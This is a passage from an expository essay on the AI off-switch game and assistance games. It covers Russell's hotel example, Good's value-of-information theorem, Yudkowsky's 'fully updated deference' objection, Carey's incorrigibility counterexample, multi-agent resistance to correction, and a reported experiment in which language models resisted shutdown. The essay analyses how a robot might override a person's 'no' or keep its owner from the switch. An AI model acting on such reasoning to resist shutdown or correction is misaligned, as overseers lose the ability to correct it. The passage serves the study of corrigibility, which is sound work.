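Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a rational person, who approves the action if *U*ₐ is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. With such a person, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. To see why, split the expected value of acting into a good part, from the cases where *U*ₐ is positive, and a bad part, from the cases where it is negative. Acting yields both parts and switching off yields neither. Deferring yields the good part alone, because she refuses in exactly the bad cases. It therefore beats acting by the size of the bad part and beats switching off by the size of the good part, and Δ is the smaller of these two margins:

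Δ = min{E[*U*ₐ | *U*ₐ > 0] Pr(*U*ₐ > 0), E[−*U*ₐ | *U*ₐ < 0] Pr(*U*ₐ < 0)}.

A robot that is certain of *U*ₐ has only one of the two parts, so Δ falls to 0 and deferring ties with the best alternative. The paper's corollary is that, unless the person is perfectly rational, such a robot has a reason to avoid deferring. If the robot is certain that an action is worth 10, and the person wrongly refuses one time in twenty, deferring is worth 9.5 and the robot should act without deferring.

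### Booking a hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) works through the argument using the example of a robot that could book its owner, Harriet, into an expensive hotel. As far as the robot can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her from −40 to 60.

- Act: the average of the range, 10
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Deferring is worth 8 more than acting because it avoids a 40 per cent chance of a booking worth −20 on average. If the range were −60 to 40, the average would be −10, so the robot would drop the idea if it had to decide alone. But deferring would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it would still propose the hotel.

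The argument works only if Harriet's decision depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a coin toss decided instead, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the robot would book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing a person at the switch with a bolt of lightning. Either can stop the robot, but only the person's intervention is evidence that the action was a bad idea.

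Neth moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that the robot is 90 per cent sure Harriet will like the hotel. (He calls her Alice.) Booking outright is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot still defers, as the theorem requires, but it gains only 0.5. If we deduct more than 0.5 for Harriet's time, this robot will book without consulting her, whereas the robot in the first example would consult her at any deduction below 8. Russell thinks this is the right behaviour, and that someone who hates interruptions shouldn't be surprised if her robot sometimes does things she dislikes.

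### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about information. The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of that theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

Suppose someone can choose an action now, or can first learn, free of charge, which of several possible results *E* has occurred. Good proved that

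Σ P(*E*) · max E[*U* | *E*] ≥ max E[*U*],

where each maximum is over the available actions. On the right, she picks the best action immediately. On the left, she picks the best action for each result, and the sum averages over the results. The left side can't be smaller, because whatever she learns she can still do what she would have done anyway. It is larger only if some result would change her choice. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test showed gains nothing from the test.

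Good's proof assumes that learning carries no penalty and leaves the available actions and their utilities unchanged. It also assumes that the learner maximizes expected utility, and that she is certain she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Neth argues that a real machine might not satisfy these last two assumptions.

Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one of them may turn down free evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading and acting on misleading evidence can be the worst outcome. Agents that represent their uncertainty by a range of probabilities, and dislike such ambiguity, can also prefer not to receive evidence. One could decline to build such machines, but Neth replies that many people are themselves wary of risk and may want their machines to be cautious too.

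Neth also doubts that a machine could be certain of updating correctly. Exact updating is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it, and an advanced machine would realize that its hardware can fail. If it assigns any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situation maximizing expected utility will require it to refuse free information. This is enough to rule out a guarantee, but it is weaker as a prediction because Neth doesn't estimate how often such situations would arise or how much would be at stake. He does give numbers for his other objection, about misread signals.

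### People who make mistakes

The theorem assumes a person who never errs, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want to rely on. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch. Russell gives the example of a naughty two-year-old trying to stop the car in the middle of a freeway. In both cases the car is nearly certain of what it ought to do, and it learns almost nothing from the child's refusal.

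Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues measured the trade-off for a robot whose belief about *U*ₐ follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*ₐ)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

*C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving an action rises as the action gets better for her. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions follow her interests. The second is what it would lose on average if she overruled it at random. In the toddler's case, σ and π′ are both close to zero, so Δ is negative and the car drives on.

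A designer who makes a robot as unsure as possible to secure its deference also makes it less useful. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but produce less value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of errors by treating an error-prone person as a perfectly rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. In this model, when she errs, her gain is the robot's loss. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this assumption counterintuitive, and it fits poorly with ordinary mistakes such as misreading a hotel's cancellation terms. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. The value of deferring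 is the good part multiplied by the probability that she approves a good action, plus the bad part multiplied by the probability that she approves a bad one.

If Harriet, in Russell's example, gives the wrong answer with probability *e* regardless of what the hotel is worth to her, the expected value of deferring to her is 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*. Booking outright has an expected value of 10, so a robot this uncertain about her preferences does better to defer as long as she is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time.

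### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

The robot in Neth's example can put up with much less. He supposes that it may mistake a yes for a no or a no for a yes, perhaps because the line is bad, or because people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. If this happens with probability *e*, deferring is worth

40.5 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × *e* = 40.5 − 41*e*.

Booking outright is worth 40, so deferring is worse once *e* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Neth gives this threshold, but the simplified formula is calculated from his figures, as is the next step, which shows what a refusal is worth to the robot.

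Suppose that *e* is 2 per cent and that the robot asks Harriet and hears "no". Two things could have happened:

- She wants the hotel and the signal is wrong: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- She doesn't want it and the signal is right: 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098

Dividing by the total, 0.116, gives a probability of about 0.155 that she wants the hotel. Booking is worth about 0.155 × 45 + 0.845 × (−5), or +2.8. The refusal has cut the expected value from 40 to 2.8. The robot would still book, even though it now thinks she probably doesn't want the hotel, because she would gain 45 if the "no" was wrong and lose only 5 if it was right.

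Such a robot still satisfies Good's theorem. Neth uses the case to distinguish learning, which leaves the robot free to choose afterwards, from deferring, which commits it to the owner's answer. At 2 per cent, listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book regardless of her answer, while deferring is worth slightly less. If the owner's signals are always right, learning and deferring are worth the same, because the robot would never want to go against her answer.

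The 1.2 per cent figure depends on people being equally likely to err whatever the stakes. If they mostly err when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues assume, their mistakes do less harm and the robot can tolerate more of them. But the threshold also falls as the robot becomes more confident, and Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will stop deferring.

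If the robot's confidence is well founded, overruling a probable slip helps Harriet. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli, Russell and others that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that the robot is acting rationally by its own standards, but he objects that whether it defers to people now depends on its prior, and a strange prior can make it ignore them for terrible reasons. The off-switch was supposed to protect people from designers who specify the reward function wrongly. Specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard, so the protection is weakest where people would need it. He illustrates this with Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the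 plan, and slightly doubtful of people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

### When the machine knows more

A machine may also bypass someone who makes no mistakes at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, give an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files from its owner's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

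| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code. This is the best they can do without further communication, and under this policy the assistant acts without giving her a chance to veto half the time.

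The assistant could remedy this by telling her which kind of code it has. She could then approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer, at no loss, to a rational person who knows everything it knows. If the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the paper gives cases in which better information for the person, or worse information for the machine, makes the machine defer less. Limited communication can have the same effect.

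So when neither player makes mistakes, the better-informed player decides. Her ownership of the computer matters only insofar as the payoffs are hers.

### Limited rationality and incomparable options

The original game begins with the robot's belief already in place. Benavoli and colleagues added a stage in which the robot forms that belief. In their model, a person sends the robot comparisons, for example that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot estimates her tastes and then cooks a new recipe, keeps to her usual one, or proposes the new one and lets her decide.

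They modelled limited rationality in two ways. In the first, random noise affects her comparisons, so she often confuses options that she likes almost equally and rarely confuses very different ones. The results are:

| | Robot certain of her tastes | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

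With fallible people, then, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not ensure it. In the second version, the person can't distinguish between options whose values are too close, and selects both. Deferring then leaves a robot that is certain of her tastes worse off only when the options are that close. If the robot is penalized for sending messages, it never defers when it is certain, even to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and his colleagues conclude that someone who values the off-switch shouldn't penalize the robot for consulting her.

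They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did, and the accuracy of their approximations made relatively little difference. This helps Russell's case in practice, because it implies that designers can get some deference without perfect Bayesian reasoning.

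A person who judges two options by several standards sometimes can't rank them, as when one risotto tastes better but the other is better for her heart. Benavoli and his colleagues gave such a person several utility functions and counted one option as better only if choosing it involved no trade-off between those functions. Deferring to her is then never clearly worse than the alternatives if she is rational. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is always clearly worse. They expect an uncertain robot to defer more often with several utility functions, since these are harder to learn than one, but they have not proved it.

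A problem arises when the robot's designers assume that a person can always rank her options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty*, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look error-prone. Someone who can't rank a job abroad against staying near her elderly father may pick the job on Monday and her father on Friday. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the change as noise, and the more noise it expects from her, the less weight it gives to her refusals. Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually make the same assumption, because they require the judge to pick one of two answers.

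### A refusal as evidence

In all these models, the robot defers because deferring has the highest expected value. Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the robot "actually benefits from being switched off", because the person will use the switch to prevent something contrary to her values. The off-switch argument therefore applies expected-utility maximization and gives the robot no other reason to obey.

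A robot that treats what people do as evidence of what they want has less reason to manipulate them than one rewarded for their approval, as in RLHF. Russell explains in the same essay that manipulating a person would only spoil the evidence. On this point, the assistance game is less open than the standard model to the charge about managing people.

It does less well by Habermas's test, which was whether a speaker accepts a refusal as an answer or treats it as an obstacle. Neth's robot does not quite do either, since it lowers its estimate from 40 to 2.8 in response to the "no" but still books the hotel. Under a right to refuse, the "no" would settle the matter whether or not it was good evidence of the person's interests. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who declines, even if he is convinced, perhaps correctly, that she is making a mistake. None of the papers on the off-switch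 game draws this comparison with Habermas, but it follows from their mathematics.

A defender of Russell could reply that people care about having the last word, and that the robot should count this among their preferences. Suppose the 2 per cent reflects Harriet's own slips. If her dislike of being overruled is greater than 2.8, the robot will cancel the booking. But the robot then obeys her refusal only when that dislike exceeds the value of booking anyway. If every other value in the example were ten times larger, booking after a "no" would be worth about 28, and a dislike just above 2.8 would no longer stop the robot.

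Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that the robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can then justify evading shutdown. This comes closer to giving people a right to switch the robot off, although designers would still have to decide whose instructions count, since the same rule would make the car stop on the freeway if the two-year-old told it to. Russell is also wary of prohibitions, because he thinks writing them is like trying to write tax law without loopholes. A robot told to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch might surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He would rather have a machine whose objective leads it to defer.

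The robot's incentive to defer depends on what it still has to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. It would also have little reason to defer if it had already learned everything it could about the person's preferences.

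## Does uncertainty only postpone maximization?

A robot that has learned everything it can about a person's preferences gains nothing by asking her what they are. Critics of assistance games infer that uncertainty only puts off the day when the machine starts to maximize. That complaint combines three claims:

- The machine maximizes expected utility at every moment, even while it defers.
- Its reason to defer shrinks as its posterior narrows.
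- Any uncertainty it can't resolve turns into an average, which works like one fixed utility function.

The first claim is true, so "postpone" is slightly misleading. The robots that waited at the desk and consulted Harriet about the hotel were already maximizing. Uncertainty delays the point at which the machine acts on its own estimate without a human check.

### How learning uses up the reason to defer

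Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the incentive to defer, Δ, for a robot that faces a perfectly rational person and has a bell-curve belief about what an action is worth to her. Whatever the mean of the curve, Δ falls to zero as the standard deviation does. For a mean of 10, their formula gives:

- Standard deviation 20: Δ = 3.96
- Standard deviation 10: Δ = 0.83
- Standard deviation 5: Δ = 0.04

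If interrupting her costs 0.1, the robot stops asking somewhere between the last two lines, when it is still far from certain.

A single piece of news can raise Δ. If the robot learns something that lowers the mean from 10 to 0 and the standard deviation from 10 to 8, Δ rises from 0.83 to about 3.2, because the action is now as likely to be bad as good. But Δ can't rise on average. A rational person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the expected value of deferring stays the same, on average, however much the robot learns beforehand. By Good's theorem, learning raises the average value of the robot's own best choice or leaves it unchanged. Δ is the difference between these two values, so on average it falls by exactly as much as learning improves the robot's own choice.

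In Russell's hotel example, the booking's value to Harriet could be anywhere from −40 to 60, and deferring to her was worth 8 more than booking. Suppose the robot learns from her old travel reviews whether the booking's value to her is above or below 10.

- More than 10: the booking is worth 35 on average and is never bad, so deferring adds nothing.
- Less than 10: the booking is worth −15 on average, so the robot would drop it if it had to decide alone. Deferring is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.

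Each case is equally likely, so the average incentive to defer falls from 8 to 0.5. The expected value of the robot's own choice rises from 10 to 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 0 = 17.5. Reading her reviews has therefore gained the robot 7.5 and reduced the value of her approval to it by the same amount.

A person's approval can still be useful to a machine that knows her preferences, because she may know a fact about the world that the machine doesn't, just as the owner of the computer knew which version it was running.

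### Why unresolvable uncertainty averages out

When the travel program could learn nothing more about its user, it used the average of its two hypotheses. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it is well known that any machine that can't learn more about the reward behaves exactly as it would if its designers replaced the whole distribution over rewards with the mean.

The proof takes one line. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of hypothesis *i*, let *U*ᵢ(*o*) be the value of outcome *o* if that hypothesis is true, and let *P*(*o* | *a*) be the probability that action *a* leads to *o*. The expected utility of *a* is

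Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*ᵢ(*o*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) [Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*o*)].

Both sides add up the same products in a different order. The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on the action and gives one number for each outcome, so it is itself a utility function. Ranking actions by their expected utility under a hundred hypotheses is the same as ranking them by their expected utility under this one function. A machine with doubts it can't resolve is therefore no more cautious than a machine without any.

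The rearrangement requires *P*(*o* | *a*) to be the same whichever hypothesis is true. This condition fails if someone who knows the truth can intervene. If the machine proposes an action and waits for her approval, the outcome depends on what she wants. The condition also fails if the machine can observe evidence about the hypotheses and adjust its plan. Uncertainty changes what a machine does only if what happens next depends on the truth in some such way.

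The average also depends on the scale chosen for each hypothesis's utilities, which no evidence about the person settles. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and unit of a utility function arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Suppose a machine gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that a garden's owner wants an orchard and that she wants a wildflower meadow. If the right garden scores 1 and the wrong one 0 under each hypothesis, the two plans tie at an average of 0.5. If the designers instead put the meadow hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 10, the meadow averages 5 and the orchard still averages 0.5, although the ranking of gardens under each hypothesis hasn't changed.

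### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long doubted that anyone knows how to make advanced AI safe, turned these points into an objection to the off-switch argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry dated 2017. He starts from an idea he finds attractive. People want to shut down a faulty machine because they have information about its proper target that it lacks, so perhaps designers could get the machine to accept shutdown for the same reason.

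Suppose the gardening machine starts with three hypotheses: its owner wants a tennis court, an orchard or a meadow. It leans towards the tennis court and begins to mark out the lines, and she comes out of the house and heads for the off-switch. It rules out the tennis court and is left with the orchard and the meadow at equal odds. Either garden, properly planted, is worth 1 if it is the one she wants and 0 if it isn't. The machine compares three policies:

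- Act now on the average, by guessing or by planting half of each: 0.5
- Shut down and leave the garden to her. She knows what she wants but is a worse gardener: 0.7
- Stay on, study her until it has a 95 per cent chance of picking the right garden, and then plant it: 0.95

If the machine had to choose between acting now and shutting down, it would shut down, even though it considers her a much worse gardener, because her plan would at least be for the right garden. Her advantage grows with the number of remaining hypotheses. With ten equally likely gardens that have nothing in common, a guess is worth only 0.1. But she loses the advantage if some compromise does well under every hypothesis. If half an orchard and half a meadow were worth 0.8 to her whichever she preferred, the machine would plant both and ignore the switch.

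Learning first is better than both shutting down and acting now whenever the machine expects to end up right more than 70 per cent of the time. The machine only has to foresee that it will learn, not what it will learn, so it already has a reason to stop her from switching it off while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Designers might try to block the argument by making the machine believe that it can't learn which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky replies that this removes the machine's reason for shutting down. The machine leaves the garden to its owner because it expects her to plant whichever she wants, an orchard or a meadow. If what she does reflects what she wants, the machine can learn it by watching her. If it doesn't, she has no advantage over the machine. And if the machine's doubts are unrelated to anything it could observe, they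 average out into a fixed utility function.

So far the owner has little to complain about except losing control, since by her own standards she gets a garden worth 0.95 instead of one worth 0.7. Yudkowsky worries about a different case, in which the machine's learning is converging on the wrong target.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose she wants the ground left alone because badgers live under it. Planting anything there is worth −5 to her, but her machine's model doesn't include this possibility. The machine still calculates that learning first is worth 0.95 and keeps her from the switch. Its plan is actually worth −5 to her, whichever garden it chooses.

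More evidence may not help. Suppose she stands in front of the digger. The machine assigns this behaviour a probability of 0.002 if she wants an orchard and 0.001 if she wants a meadow. Both probabilities are very low, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so the probability that she wants an orchard rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The machine becomes more confident about what to plant, even though she was trying to stop the planting.

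A human statistician who saw something that had a probability of one in five hundred under her favourite hypothesis would begin to suspect that she had left something out. Designers could program a machine to look for new hypotheses when this happens, which would help if the search could find the one about the badgers. But the designers would then have to get the rule for finding hypotheses right in advance too, and Yudkowsky argues that they could not count on correcting it later. A machine that expects its present rule to lead it to the best target has the same reason to resist a change to that rule as a machine with a fixed goal has to resist a change to its goal.

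Arbital states the general point in terms of *T*, the target a machine would have after updating on all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is uncertain now but will end up with *T* should be as willing or unwilling to accept correction as one that had *T* from the beginning. Nobody needs to correct the machine if *T* is what people value, but if it isn't, the machine's earlier uncertainty won't protect them.

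*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, the programmers have mistakenly typed a plus instead of the minus, so the machine calculates the risky plan's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky plan whatever probabilities it assigns to the values of θ and whatever the person tells it.

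Five per cent of the time the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. An off-switch that she can use before the damage is done makes no difference, because the machine's program assigns shutting down a value of 0 and carrying on an expected value of at least 2. The machine's prior over θ is correct and it stays properly uncertain about θ throughout, but the mistake is in a part of the program that it treats as certain.

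Carey then tried some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machines shut down too. A shutdown reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it, for example because the machine can reuse the parts.

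Carey works through only the case of the misplaced sign, but he says that a trivial change to the example would make a wrong prior cause the same problem. His probabilities and losses are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often real machines would behave this way. But the example does show why the theorem about deferring to a rational person gives no protection here. The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about that person's preferences are correct.

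Smitha Milli, Russell and others had proposed a test for such errors. The machine obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If not, the machine keeps obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't distinguish "shut down" from "carry on". Its model will appear to have predicted every order correctly, so after the trial the machine will carry on even if told to shut down. He prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

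Specialists disagreed about whether a machine should treat a shutdown order as evidence. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and her colleagues considered this a feature, and Carey considered it a bug. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which a machine in an assistance game does shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Among other things, the machine must know everything she observes, and she must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, a condition few households would meet for long.

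### Russell's replies

The blogger Scott Alexander put Yudkowsky's objection to Russell and relayed their exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. Alexander illustrated the objection with a machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, then kills them and makes the paperclips.

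Alexander reported that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell objected that this is true only of systems that consist entirely of deep learning, and that AlphaZero, for example, is essentially an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky conceded that people can build systems that pursue clear goals in artificial environments, but said they can't build systems that pursue goals concerning real objects beyond their sensors. AssistanceZero, which came out three years later, supports both Russell and Yudkowsky, since it plays an assistance game well but only inside Minecraft.

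Russell also rejected the complaint that he had only replaced the problem of writing down human preferences with that of writing down a rule for learning them. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down a method for finding square roots and proving that it works does not evade the question. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule could be far simpler than the preferences it learns, and that this was progress towards a machine nobody would need to correct, but he denied that it was progress towards one that people could correct. If the rule is wrong, the machine acts on whatever it has learned from the rule, and the fact that the rule was about human beings does not make the machine any more likely to stop.

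Russell's remaining reply was that the machine really would let people switch it off. He argued that it would start from a weak prior and converge gradually, and that until it converged it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that the machine can foresee this point and protect itself until it arrives. Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action that the machine can propose. If there is any chance that the human would object, for example because the machine is blocking the railway line, it has a reason to ask about that too.

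I think Russell is right about this step if the person is rational and the machine's model of her is correct. The owner would then refuse to let the gardener study her only if being studied were worse for her than having the gardener shut down. A machine that overrides her refusal must model her as mistaken or as having misunderstood what it was going to do next.

Misunderstanding is easy when the person has few ways to answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to a hundred rounds and two possible actions. For example, a robot might have a hundred dinners to cook and know two recipes. It proposes one, and its owner, who can only say "go ahead" or "shut down", says "shut down". The robot learns that this recipe is worse than nothing, but learns nothing about the other. If the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per dinner, staying on to propose it is worth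 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

The remedy is to let her say "wait" as well. If she is rational and still says "shut down", she must think neither recipe is worth having, so the robot has no reason to stay on. According to the essay, however, people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions, and the robot can avoid long plans only by asking constantly. A commenter on the essay adds that her mistakes matter less than they seem to, because the robot can allow for them if it knows exactly how she goes wrong. In the commenter's view, the serious trouble comes when the robot's model of her mistakes, or its prior over her values, is wrong.

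Alexander took much the same view of the exchange, though he didn't say who was right. He thinks the dispute is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell thought this would require a foolish prior, one that gave probability only to paperclips in various colours. He added that if the prior excluded people's true preferences but allowed a version only 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, far more than they could achieve for themselves.

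Russell measures the difference between the machine's utility function and people's preferences by how much people lose. That makes his conclusion secure, but designers can't measure the loss in advance. They can only check whether the utility function agrees with people's judgements on the cases they think of. Suppose it agrees on 999 plans out of 1,000, none of them worth more than 1, and values the last at 5 when it is really worth −50. A maximizer will choose the last plan because the error gives it the highest score. Yudkowsky expects something like this from every learning rule that anyone currently knows how to state. He doesn't prove it, and Russell doesn't prove that a broad prior would avoid the problem.

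### Is the fault in the prior?

A defender of assistance games can go further and argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the machine's prior gives the true preferences some probability and the machine reasons well, then it is probably right when it concludes that shutdown would be bad for people, and they should be glad that it stayed on. If it is wrong, it has a bad prior or reasons badly, and either fault would also spoil almost any other design.

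This diagnosis seems correct, but it doesn't help the engineers, who wanted an off-switch in case they got the prior wrong. In theory, a prior that covers every possible computer program and favours the shorter ones would leave nothing out, but no computer could calculate it. A real machine would have to use shortcuts, and Carey argues that these would have to be free of bugs and suited to every future situation in which the machine's values might go wrong. Competition makes the problem worse if developers choose systems more for their capabilities than for how accurately they represent their own uncertainty.

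A middle position accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion for a machine that has learned everything but denies that it matters soon. Learning can take a long time. A machine with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them on a single question if there is more than one chance in a million that the answer would double what it achieves. In the meantime, cognitive scientists might improve their models of human error as fast as engineers improve the machines, so that the best available guess about what people want is always good enough to act on. A machine might also learn early on that people want to be able to correct it, which is much simpler than the rest of what they want.

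That hope is reasonable for a short period, or for one in which AI does much of the cognitive science. It also makes safety depend on the models of human error staying ahead, while the machine's uncertainty now only gives people time to improve those models.

### Deference without uncertainty

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to build deference in directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximize a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to build. It offers a way to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates. Nayebi (2026) likewise makes openness to correction and shutdown a separate goal that ranks above the task, so designers needn't specify all of human morality first.

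Benavoli and colleagues, who proposed ranking the shutdown instruction above everything else, start from a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He proved that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to prevent or cause the pressing. To avoid this, they make the person's preference depend on her instruction, so that she prefers shutdown when she says "shut down" and not otherwise. They concede that a machine would find this simple rule hard to learn from examples of her choices. Writing the rule into the machine's instructions may not be enough either. In the shutdown experiment with language models, most models resisted more when the researchers put the permission to shut them down in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence.

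A December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that for doubt to last, a machine would have to keep believing that its own reasoning may be flawed while it became confident about nearly everything else. The essay notes that it is easy to write a toy prior that never gives up this belief, but doing the same for a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement. It is also sceptical of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's less demanding idea that a machine roughly willing to accept correction will help its designers make it more so. Engineers can fix the faults that show up in tests, but others will appear only after the machine has changed its circumstances and itself.

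Even a solution that works for one machine might not work for several. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that machines that each accept correction when acting alone can resist it as a group once they respond strategically to one another.

### Maximizing the right target

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and the machine ends up with exactly the target its owner would endorse, including the weight she gives to having the last word. A follower of Horkheimer would still object that the machine does not judge whether its ends are worth pursuing. He would have made the same objection before it learned anything, because it was no more able to judge whether the orchard or the meadow was worth planting when it gave them even odds than it is now that it is 95 per cent sure which one she wants. His objection therefore does not depend on whether uncertainty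 only postpones maximization.

The charge that the machine reduces values to quantities is strongest while the machine is uncertain. To average over its hypotheses, it has to put two incompatible ideas of a good garden on a common scale, and somebody has to choose that scale. Once the machine has settled on the right hypothesis, it no longer needs to trade one idea against the other, so learning weakens this charge.

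The charge that such a machine manages people becomes stronger once its uncertainty ends. While it is uncertain, it avoids manipulating its owner because that would spoil its evidence about what she wants. Once it has finished learning, her choices give it no new information, and it can only treat her disagreement as a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that the best policy for such a machine is to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act alone. A person whose gardener worked this way might get a better garden, but however good the planting was, she would have good reason to feel that he had used her as a source of information and then shut her out of her own garden.

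The basic game takes existing wants as given because it holds the human's preferences constant. A machine that has finished learning them therefore goes on serving the wants she had at that point. If her preferences can change, the machine never quite finishes learning them, and she keeps some control over it.

The case also assumes that the machine can find the right reward function, which may be impossible. The machine learns from what people do, and many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. Even after unlimited observation, it might have several hypotheses and no way to choose between them, and it would then act on their average.

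## Do people's choices reveal what they value?

A machine that learns what people want by watching them needs a rule that connects wants to actions. The robot at the desk used the probability that its owner would bin a letter under each hypothesis. It couldn't have learned these probabilities from seeing her bin the letter, so its designers had to supply them. With different probabilities, the same action would have supported the opposite conclusion.

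The simplest such rule is that people choose what they prefer. It comes from economics, and most methods for learning preferences still use some version of it.

### From shopping baskets to reward functions

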